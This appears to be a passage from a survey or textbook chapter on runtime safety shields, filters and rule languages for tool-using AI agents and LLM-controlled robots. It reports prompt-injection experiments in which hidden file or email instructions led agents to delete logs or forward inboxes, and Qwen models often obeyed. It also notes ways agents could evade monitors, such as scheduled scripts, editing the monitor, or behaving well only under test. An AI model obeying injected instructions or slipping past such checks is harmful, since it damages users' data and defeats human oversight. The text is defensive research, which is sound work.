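For an agent that uses tools, we can define the state without including the model's internals. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) treat the model as an opaque controller that its owner may replace within months, and the software around it as the plant. A shield between the two permits or blocks each tool call.

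The state is a short list of yes-or-no facts called **predicates**. In their main example, an agent works in a simulated file system, and the predicates are whether it

- is in the protected production directory,
- has permission to write,
- has received confirmation for the change, and
- has already issued a destructive call.

This gives 16 possible states instead of an endless variety of transcripts. The agent has six possible actions (read, change permissions, write, delete, send and halt), so there are 96 state-action pairs. The list of predicates is an abstraction in the same sense as the model of the water tank.

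Baheri and Wei make four assumptions:

1. Once we know the predicates and the next call, the rest of the transcript tells us nothing more about which predicates will hold afterwards. This is the Markov property, and it is another way of saying that the predicates are a genuine state.
2. Harm is irreversible. An unsafe state stays unsafe whatever the agent does next.
3. The agent can always halt, which hands control to a human and ends the task safely. This is the fallback policy.
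4. The environment responds to a call in the same way whoever makes it. A file system usually does, as long as the description of the call includes everything relevant, such as which directory it affects.

The engineer must also list the possible results of each call, but not their probabilities. Those come from logs of an agent at work.

### From logs to a guarantee

Suppose the logs show that a call led to confirmation in half of its uses. The true probability could be a little higher or lower, so Baheri and Wei replace the estimate with a set of probabilities that the data can't rule out. For a call with *k* possible results and *n* recorded uses, the set contains every distribution within a total distance

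$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

of the observed frequencies. *R* is the number of state-action pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the truth. With two results, 4,000 uses, 96 pairs and δ = 5%, β is about 0.064. The true probability of confirmation is then between about 47% and 53%.

An agent chooses its next action partly based on what has just happened, so the amount of data on each call depends on earlier results. Baheri and Wei keep the formula valid by fixing *n* for each pair before looking at the logs, then using the first *n* records and discarding the rest. If there are fewer than *n* records, the set contains every distribution over the listed results, so a dangerous call that never appears in the logs is treated as one that might cause harm every time.

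The shield then needs the greatest possible risk. Let $\bar V_k(s)$ be an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *k* more calls. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a halt. Before any more calls, it is 0 in all other states too, and after that

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a\in D(s)}\;\max_{p\in C(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

*D*(*s*) contains the calls that the shield permits, and *C*(*s*, *a*) is the set of probabilities from the logs. The solution to the inner maximum is to move up to β/2 of the probability from the least risky results to the most risky. Suppose a call usually does no harm but leads, in 2% of recorded uses, to a state with a risk of 0.5. The plain estimate of its risk is 0.02 · 0.5 = 0.01. With β/2 = 0.032, the robust estimate is (0.02 + 0.032) · 0.5 = 0.026.

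In the earlier recursions for safe sets, the controller chose actions that avoid failure, but here both maxima select for failure. Nobody knows what the language model will do, so we assume that it always makes the most dangerous permitted call, which means the system can only be made safe by removing calls from the permitted set.

Baheri and Wei start with a shield that permits every call, then remove one call in one state at a time until the risk at the start of the task is within a chosen limit. They prefer removals that lower the risk a lot and would hardly affect a competent agent. The procedure always reaches the limit because a shield that permits only halting has zero risk, but the procedure may not find the least restrictive shield.

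Their main theorem then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs,

$$\Pr(\text{harm within } T \text{ calls}) \le \bar V_T(s_0) \quad \text{for every controller behind the shield,}$$

where *s*₀ is the starting state. The controller may use the whole transcript, act at random or try to cause harm. A company can therefore replace the model without recomputing anything, provided that the tools, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same. Baheri and Wei note that shields have always covered every controller in this way. Their contribution is to obtain the numbers from ordinary logs without assuming a known model of the environment.

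### The experiments of Baheri and Wei

The first tests used a 7 × 7 grid with a forbidden block in the middle. The true probabilities for this grid are available, so the certified risk can be compared with the true risk. With 12,000 logged runs and a risk limit of 10%, the shield certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. In 100 repetitions with new logs at each of two log sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound. However, the shield was so cautious that it forbade about half of all state-action pairs. It would have forbidden a quarter if it could have used the discarded records.

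In the file system, the agent's task is to get confirmation and then write a change in production. It can do harm by gaining access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either. A simpler shield treated the logged frequencies as exact, so it gave both harmful sequences a probability of zero, certified zero risk and blocked nothing. An adversarial controller then caused harm every time. With the robust shield, which blocked about four of the 96 pairs, the adversarial controller caused no harm.

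Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind the robust shield. One was the scripted agent. The others were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two levels of randomness. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, and after four refusals in a row the run halted. The results for five of the seven were:

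| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no randomness | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no randomness | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no randomness | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with randomness | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

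None of the 1,050 shielded runs ended in harm, so at 95% confidence the average rate of harm is below 0.29%. Without randomness, the 7B model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked runs, and the shield stopped this by blocking only the deletions. The 3B model became much more useful with the shield, because it tended to change permissions before it had confirmation, and after a refusal it went back and completed the step it had skipped. The 1.5B model always started with a forbidden call and never finished the task.

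These models are small, but the theorem doesn't depend on their size. The more serious limitation is that Baheri and Wei designed both the file system and the predicates, so they knew which facts mattered. A capable agent with a real command line could write a script that deletes the logs overnight. If "write" is a single type of call and no predicate records scheduled scripts, the harm happens outside the state the shield tracks. The proof holds for any model behind the shield, but only if the tools behave as the predicates and the lists of results describe.

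### Testing the choice of predicates

The first assumption is that the predicates are a genuine state. If so, what happens after a given call in a given state can't depend on which state came before. Baheri and Wei use logs to test this, comparing the results of each call across different previous states and checking whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

They found no significant difference in any of the state-action pairs with enough data, 15 in the file system and 160 on the grid. When they deleted the predicate for confirmation, four of the seven testable pairs failed, because without it the state is the same whether or not the agent has confirmation.

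Failing the test shows that the predicates leave out something relevant, but they can pass and still be incomplete. Suppose confirmation expires after ten calls, and the agent that produced the logs always writes within three. Every test passes, but the certificate is wrong for a slower agent. Looking further back would help only up to a point, because it splits the same data among more cases. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, two of the seven testable pairs failed instead of four, and on the grid they had too little data to test any pair. The test also can't check the engineer's list of possible results, which the shield relies on for calls that never appear in the logs.

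Small violations can matter too. Baheri and Wei prove that if the transcript can shift the probabilities of a call's results by a total of η, the bound on risk over *T* calls rises by at most *T*η/2. In the file system, *T* is 10 and the risk limit is 5%, so η must be at most 0.01 for this formula to keep the increase within the limit. Chance alone could produce a difference of 0.20 in the file-system test, so an engineer can't establish from the logs that η is that small and has to choose a value and defend it on other grounds.

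An engineer who adds a predicate after a failed test needs new logs to certify the shield, because the guarantee assumes that the predicates were chosen without looking at the certification data.

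## Unknown dynamics and the need for a safe fallback

A safety filter needs a model of the system to predict where an action leads, and a safer action to take when it rejects that one. Both are often available for robots that take orders from a language model, because engineers can measure how a robot moves and most robots can stop, but often neither is available for software agents on the open internet.

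### A language model behind a conventional filter

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o drove two small robots. One was a simulated TurtleBot3, tested among obstacles and in a furnished house, and the other was a real miniature car in a laboratory. GPT-4o received the TurtleBot3's position, heading, distance to the goal and range-sensor readings, and output speeds and turning rates for the next three steps. The filter checked each plan before the robot moved.

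Hafez and colleagues predicted the robots' motion from recorded data rather than equations. They recorded 600 steps of noisy driving in an empty space and used the data to compute, for each step of a plan, a region that must contain the robot. The region allows for noise and for gaps between the recorded situations. If it overlaps an obstacle, the filter gradually adjusts the commands to move the region away from the obstacle. If this doesn't produce a safe plan within one time step, the robot continues with the last plan found to be safe.

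Every plan that passes must end with the robot stopped, so safety can be proved by a short induction. At the start, the robot can brake and stay where it is. At each later step, it either gets a new plan that passes or follows the rest of the old one. Like the guarantees of other shields, this one holds for any controller behind the filter. It assumes that the robot can stop within a known number of steps and then stand still indefinitely, that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them at once, and that the recorded data are good enough to bound its behaviour.

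The TurtleBot3 had no collisions in any of the tested configurations and could pass within 0.1 m of an obstacle. A filter that checked only one step ahead needed 0.5 m and still failed to prevent some collisions. The check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds per step, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. Hafez and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to keep the speed at 0.1 m/s or more, because they had found that it might otherwise answer with zero. In practice, this meant that the filter determined when the robot stopped.

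*Large Language Models in the Loop* recommends a similar division of labour for control systems in general. The language model adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the machine stable from one millisecond to the next. The survey treats the model's mistakes as a disturbance δ added to the ideal setting, with a bound on how often large mistakes occur:

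$$\Pr(\|\delta\| > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon).$$

If the fast controller tolerates bounded disturbances, the whole system should stay close to its target, with a deviation that grows with the size of the model's mistakes and the time between calls to it. The survey presents this as a design template, not a theorem, and identifies the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Using the template would also require establishing β for the particular model and task. Hafez and colleagues do not need β because their filter can overrule a mistake of any size.

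In some systems, a language model also helps to write the rule. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Pappas and Hassani, 2025) describes RoboGuard, in which a language model shielded from malicious prompts turns general safety rules into temporal-logic constraints for the robot's surroundings. A conventional algorithm then changes the robot's plan to satisfy them. *From Words to Safety* (2025) similarly translates spoken or written constraints into a form that a navigation filter can enforce. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) checks a command against properties drawn from a robot safety standard before any code runs, then monitors conditions for aborting the task. The algorithm may enforce such a rule perfectly, but the robot can still do harm if the language model wrote the wrong rule.

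The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes SanDRA, a method for driving that permits only actions whose reachable sets stay within provably safe bounds. This method also depends on physical limits, because the car can only accelerate, brake and turn so fast, whatever the language model commands.

### What changes in open environments

A software agent has no such physical limits on the effects of its actions, and the people it deals with adapt to it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of human drivers, who may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, so a safety record from the first year may not hold in the third. Users may likewise learn to trust an assistant and stop checking its work.

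Websites and tools also change. A robot's wheels will respond to a command in much the same way next month, but a software update can change what a command does overnight. Logs from before the update may then no longer describe the system accurately, just as the filter's predicted stopping distance was wrong for the car with worn brakes.

An adversary is worse than a random disturbance because it looks for whatever the designer left out. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that experts evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. A filter can allow for the worst wind because wind speed has a limit, but it's much harder to list the worst text an agent might read on a web page.

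Even the boundary of the environment may differ from the one the designer intended. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Any safety proof that assumed the intended boundary of those tests was the real one would have been invalid.

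### The proposal to build a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want to supply the missing model. The 17 researchers include David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects the world and how uncertain those effects are. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
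- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, including how much risk society will tolerate. Ideally, people would decide this collectively.
- A **verifier** produces evidence, open to audit, that the system meets the specification *relative to* the world model.

The strongest kind of evidence is a proof that covers all inputs. An upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts, as does an estimate of that bound that becomes accurate with more computation.

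The robot filter of Hafez and colleagues fits this description on a small scale. Its world model is the set of regions computed from recorded driving, its specification is the list of obstacles, and its verifier tests whether the two overlap. Baheri and Wei's shield for a file system fits too. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do the same for far more capable systems with much wider effects.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their argument with the weakness of testing. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a failure, they say, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. Even that overstates the evidence, since a car with exactly this failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only while being tested, which no number of similar tests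 would reveal.

They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but bridge builders had an easier task because they didn't have to design against an adversary searching for weaknesses.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about AI in the physical world will at best concern rough approximations of that world over short periods. The scheduled script that Baheri and Wei's predicates would not catch is a small example of what such an approximation can miss.

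Erring on the side of caution doesn't solve this problem. A world model that allows for every possible reader, including the burglar who asks about the same alarm as the shop owner, leaves hardly any permitted answers, and one that excludes unlikely readers gives no guarantee about them. The specification is also difficult to write. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them.

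Defenders can reply that the world model has to cover only the effects relevant to the specification. For example, proving that an agent never writes outside one directory requires a model of the operating system but not of society. The disagreement is then about how many serious harms have to pass through a narrow, well-understood point like the operating system. Deleting files has to pass through such a point, but persuading somebody to do something foolish does not.

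More recent work tries to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a simpler, symbolic version of it that software can verify. It cites earlier results in which researchers could measure the abstraction error, which is how far the simpler model departs from the system it represents. These results suggest that the components exist, but the full agent is still a proposal.

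*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction does not establish that a world model is safe. Errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or execution as well as through the dynamics, and later updates can preserve them. Even rare errors matter, because a planner searches for the command with the best predicted result. If a model correctly predicts the results of 999 commands in 1,000 but wrongly predicts that the last one will finish the task instantly and without side effects, the planner will pick that command repeatedly.

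### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Control engineers have long worked with components they can't fully model or verify. They usually back up the complicated controller with a simple, well-understood one. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Lui Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but unproven. A checker allows the fast program only to rearrange the items, then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the combination always sorts correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

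Commands to a machine are harder to check, since there may be no quick way to tell whether a steering command is correct. But it is enough to check that the simple controller could still recover after the command. This is the idea behind the **Simplex architecture**, which Sha and others had worked on since before 2001. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. When the sophisticated controller is flying the aircraft, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

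*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state **recoverable** if the simple fallback controller, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states forever. The recoverable states are therefore a forward invariant set under that controller, and this set may be much smaller than the safe set. A monitor has to switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable, so engineers typically subtract a margin from the recoverable set for how far the system can move before the next check.

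For the car heading for the wall at 20 m/s with *b* = 5 m/s², the fallback is full braking, and the recoverable states are those at least 40 m from the wall. If the monitor checks once a second and the driver accelerates at 1 m/s², the car travels 20.5 m between checks and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 44.1 m to stop, so the monitor must switch to braking if the car is within 64.6 m of the wall. With 100 checks a second, that threshold falls to 40.24 m.

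According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on critical systems and to update software while it was running. They have since put it around neural networks, but still have to design the switching rule separately for each system. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues note that in the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently after a switch. They add a rule for handing control back and retrain the neural network on the mistakes that caused the switch.

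Sha also requires that faults in the complicated component cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs in time. A software agent that can edit its own monitor, or use up the computing time the monitor needs, has no reliable fallback, even if the fallback itself works well.

### Predictive safety filters

Simplex needs a set of recoverable states in advance. A **predictive safety filter** instead searches for an escape plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter look for *N* actions that solve

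$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \|a_0-a_{\text{prop}}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{i+1}=F(s_i,a_i),\;\; s_i \in K,\;\; s_N \in E .$$

*K* is the constraint set, and *E* is a small set inside it in which a known controller can keep the system forever. The system takes only the first action of the plan, $a_0$, and the filter searches again at the next step. If some escape plan begins with the proposed action, the filter leaves that action unchanged.

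Take the car at 60 m and 20 m/s, with steps of one second, and let *E* contain the states in which it is standing still without having hit the wall. If the driver accelerates at 1 m/s², the car will be 39.5 m from the wall and need 44.1 m to stop, so no escape plan begins that way. The nearest acceptable action is to hold the speed. The car is then exactly 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the rest of the plan is four seconds of full braking. (The barrier function with α = 0.5 would already have made it brake at 60 m.)

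If the search fails after succeeding one step earlier, the filter follows the remaining *N* − 1 actions of the last plan until the system reaches *E*. The guarantee holds at every step because the system never takes an action without already having a complete plan for reaching *E*. Hafez and colleagues' proof for their robots has the same structure, with standing still as *E*.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) compares the three main types of filter by how they represent the safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the set explicitly, a barrier function describes it with a formula, and a predictive filter defines it implicitly as the states from which an escape plan exists. The predictive filter can therefore start from a small, simple set *E* and certify a much larger region by planning. But it has to solve a larger optimization problem at every step, and for nonlinear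 systems that problem is usually not a quadratic program. A variant called model predictive shielding needs less computation because it only simulates one fixed fallback policy to check whether it would work.

Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for errors in the model by tightening the limits along the plan. At step *i*, the limits shrink by the fraction

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

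where ε reflects the size of the errors and ρ, between 0 and 1, is smaller if feedback corrects deviations faster. Their test was a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging down (0°) to upright (180°) without leaving the range from −60° to 185°. They used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and plans of 20 steps. By the last step the limits have shrunk by 38%, to a range from about −37° to 114°. That is acceptable here because each escape plan leads back down. With plans of 58 steps or more, the formula would leave no permitted states at all, so looking further ahead doesn't make up for a poor model.

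The pendulum reached the upright position after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of experience, without breaking any limits. The same learner broke limits when it ran without the filter. The proof shows that for every ε, the guarantee holds with the chosen probability if the model error is small enough. It doesn't give usable numbers, so Wabersich and Zeilinger used repeated simulations to help set ε and ρ.

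Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small departures from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it penalises exceeding the limits instead of forbidding it. Its solution steers the system back towards states where the original filter can again find a plan.

### When refusing is a safe fallback

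A chatbot's usual fallback is to refuse. In control terms, refusal is a valid fallback in a given state if no failure follows when the system does nothing further. Refusing most questions meets this condition, since someone who doesn't get an answer is usually no worse off than before, and so does stopping an agent before it deletes a file. Baheri and Wei assume that halting is always safe, which was reasonable for the tasks they tested.

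Refusal is a less reasonable fallback once an agent has begun something it must finish. Suppose an agent cancels a traveller's flight to book a better one, then refuses to make the booking because the payment page looks suspicious. The refusal may be correct, but the traveller now has no flight. By the logic of Simplex, the agent should have cancelled the old flight only once it held the new one, or if somebody else could complete the booking. Programmers already have similar tools, such as backups and database transactions that either complete or change nothing.

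Stopping drug delivery can be a safe fallback in one medical device and a dangerous one in another. Sha describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. If the pump stops, the patient is in pain but does not die of an overdose. Phan and colleagues tested their architecture on a simulated artificial pancreas, where cutting off insulin altogether would endanger the patient.

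Handing control to a person also takes time. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over a car moving at 20 m/s, the car travels 200 m before the driver has control, so the handover is a valid fallback only if the car can drive safely without the driver for that distance.

### Training a language model to recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, build a guardrail for cases in which refusing isn't safe. Their system, ReGuard, detects dangerous actions and chooses replacements. They define failure by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by the content of the text.

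ReGuard uses the value from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability without an opponent, but includes the choice of actions, which Karnik and Bansal left out. *Q*(*z*, *a*) is this value when the agent first takes action *a*, where *z* is an internal summary of what the agent has recently observed and done. ReGuard allows the proposed action if its *Q* is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest *Q*.

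Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate *Q* by trial and error in a simulator. The scores that the model gives to possible next tokens serve as the values of *Q*. The basic training rule is

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s^+) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s^+),\; \max_{a^+} Q(z^+,a^+)\Big\},$$

where ℓ is again the margin to failure, a plus sign marks the next step and γ = 0.99. The discount γ makes the training converge, but it also makes the result slightly too optimistic. Suppose a car will keep a margin of 1 m for ten steps and then unavoidably end up 0.1 m inside an obstacle. The true value is −0.1, but the rule gives 1 − 1.1 · 0.99¹⁰, or about +0.005, which counts as safe.

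#### The driving test

The first test used a simulated car on a track with two fixed obstacles. The car moved at constant speed, so it could not brake. Every half second, the agent received the car's position and its distances to the obstacles as text, and chose to steer left, right or straight on. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the track safely.

| Guardrail | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
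| Trained with direct access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy that guardrail's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, untrained | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the guardrail that had the exact position and heading, which shows that a small language model can learn a usable safety value from text. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because ReGuard had trained for 66 hours on this task, with the obstacles in the same places, while GPT-5 had only the prompt and hardly any time to reason. The guardrail trained on a language model's judgments is a better comparison. It used the same small model as ReGuard but succeeded much less often, so training on real outcomes seems to matter a great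 deal.

ReGuard's monitor was too permissive. It passed 99% of the actions from which its own fallback would recover, but also 44% of those from which the fallback would not. Discounting doesn't explain this, because Pandya and colleagues added a term for reaching the end of the track in the driving tests, and with that term discounting errs on the cautious side. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake and rejected nearly everything, including 98% of the recoverable actions.

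Pandya and colleagues then had ReGuard supervise three other language models as they drove, without retraining it. They compared it with a classifier, based on the design of Llama Guard, that they had trained to predict whether the next step would end in a collision. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused, whereas a real car would still be moving. The classifier didn't raise the share of cars that reached the end of the track.

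Giving the classifier a recovery policy hardly helped, even when that policy had scored 81.9% by itself. The classifier had learned the boundary of the constraint set, so it flagged only actions that led straight into an obstacle, when it was often too late to steer away. A fallback has to take over earlier, at the boundary of the safe set. Pandya and colleagues therefore train the monitor and the fallback together, so that the monitor triggers while the fallback can still recover.

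#### Shopping and advice to a driver

In the second test, the agent read the text of a simulated shopping page and had to get the cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any training. The three untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five. With eight carts, a difference of two or three could easily be chance. A few lines of code that remove the five most expensive items would also solve the task whenever a solution exists.

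The third test returned to the track, but now the agent could only advise a driver, played by another language model. One version of the driver had no particular personality. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise did something else. ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering action, so the test measured whether it could get the driver to take it. When ReGuard spoke up only if the driver's intended action seemed dangerous, the results were:

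| Driver | Success alone | Success with ReGuard | Failure alone | Failure with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personality | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Responds only to urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. It clearly helped, although more than half of the runs with the second driver still failed. With that driver, it stressed the danger and put its advice in capital letters. Real people might start to ignore warnings so frequent and forceful, and a simulated driver with a fixed personality can't show whether they would.

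Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee for ReGuard, though they note that statistical methods could provide one after training. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably predicts outcomes. Such a simulator is easy to write for a shopping cart or a car on a track, but simulating people who act on medical or financial advice would require much the same world model that Dalrymple and colleagues hope to build. The specification also has to stay fixed, because each guardrail learns the margin to one kind of failure. Changing the specification would mean training again, and the original training took 150 hours on one graphics card for the shopping task.

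## Checking harm one step at a time

The last of the four assumptions is that a check can decide, before each action, whether that action would break the rule. This takes one line of arithmetic for the car, but for an agent, how hard the check is depends on the rule. A program can compare a payment with a limit and be right every time, but whether an e-mail contains private data depends on what the text means, and any judge will sometimes get that wrong.

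### Exact rules and judged rules

An exact rule uses only facts that the system records. A judged rule also needs a classifier or language model to interpret something.

| Rule | What the check needs | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Never write outside one directory | the file path | exact |
| Never send one recipient more than 1,000 a day | the recipient, the amount, the date and a running total | exact |
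| Send nothing after the user revokes access | whether the user has revoked it | exact |
| Never e-mail private data to an unapproved address | the address and the meaning of the text | judged |
| Never help anybody cause harm | the meaning of the text, the reader's aims and what follows | judged |

The cap, the revocation rule and the rule about private data are Ray's rules for the e-mail and payment assistant in the first section.

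Exact rules can still fail if they rely on wrong information. The daily cap needs a clock that the agent can't change, and a harmless-looking file path may be a link to a protected file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that deal with such problems. One of them, ZTAC, works out which object a command will reach before deciding whether to allow the command.

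An engineer can sometimes replace a rule that needs a judge with a stricter, exact rule that doesn't. For example, "Never e-mail anybody outside the company" prevents most leaks of private data by e-mail, but it also blocks every harmless message to a customer.

### Rule languages for agents

Several research groups have designed small languages for writing such rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this rule for an assistant with access to a bank account:

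```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, here an attempted transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies when the recipient is not a family member. The software then pauses and asks the user. Other rules can stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider. A check can use the whole history of the run, so AgentSpec can also express a daily cap.

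The rule language is exact, but the checks it uses may not be. `is_to_family_member` can look up the recipient in a list, but `contains_sensitive_info` requires interpreting the message, so any rule that uses it depends on judgment. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that the available checks and observations determine which requirements a rule can express, and that the rule must also preserve what its author meant.

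Wang and colleagues tested rules on an agent that had received risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. Their results add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules stopped 333. The researchers then inspected the stopped programs and let 58 run because they could do no harm. The rules missed little, but the researchers had written them from descriptions of these same risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code in cases the model had not seen.

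With the rules in place, a simulated household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories of hazard. Without them, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, with the highest rate for breaking and dropping things. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. One rule let the robot pour water only onto objects from a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The robot can then check the list instead of judging whether water would cause damage, which works as long as somebody has listed the right objects.

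*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default and blocks every call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the call's arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has e-mailed. At first, the agent may only search for that e-mail. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent e-mails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission to read e-mails and post there. Once it has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules allow posts only to that name. If a hidden instruction in one of the e-mails leads the agent to try to forward the inbox to a stranger, the call fails because no rule allows sending e-mail.

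A language model writes these rules and proposes changes as the task develops, so hidden instructions could influence it too. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, to compare the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore never grow unless the user, or a setting chosen in advance, approves it.

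On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data an agent reads may contain hostile instructions, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver prevented nothing in that test. The improvement came from the rules, most of which GPT-4o had written. This result is encouraging evidence about the model's rules, but the proof doesn't cover the improvement.

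A Progent rule examines one call at a time, so it can cap a single transfer but not a day's total. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task requires, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller, or an attack on what the agent writes to its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that writing them by hand is error-prone.

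*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a solver to check each action, in this case against fixed logical rules. In tests on a financial task and a simulated attempt to move data out of a company, no attack succeeded, and the solver blocked no legitimate action. The guarantee depends heavily on two assumptions. The logical formula must describe the action faithfully, because the solver checks only the formula, and the agent must be unable to bypass or alter the checker.

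### What a gate can enforce with perfect information

Ray asks which rules any such device can enforce. A **gate** receives each proposed action before it takes effect and allows or blocks it. A gate should be *sound*, meaning it never lets a violation through, whatever sequence of actions is proposed, and *transparent*, meaning it never interferes with a sequence that obeys the rule.

Suppose first that every check inside the rule is always right. Ray proves that a gate can then be both sound and transparent exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise every bad prefix. If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the history and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix.

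A gate that checks one action at a time can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though every beginning of that sequence could still continue in a way that obeys the rule. The gate therefore has to allow each action, and so it allows the whole sequence.

Ray's example is the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with one that the agent was about to confirm. The edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate must decide at once. Substituting a different action doesn't help either. The designer can instead change the rule to "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property.

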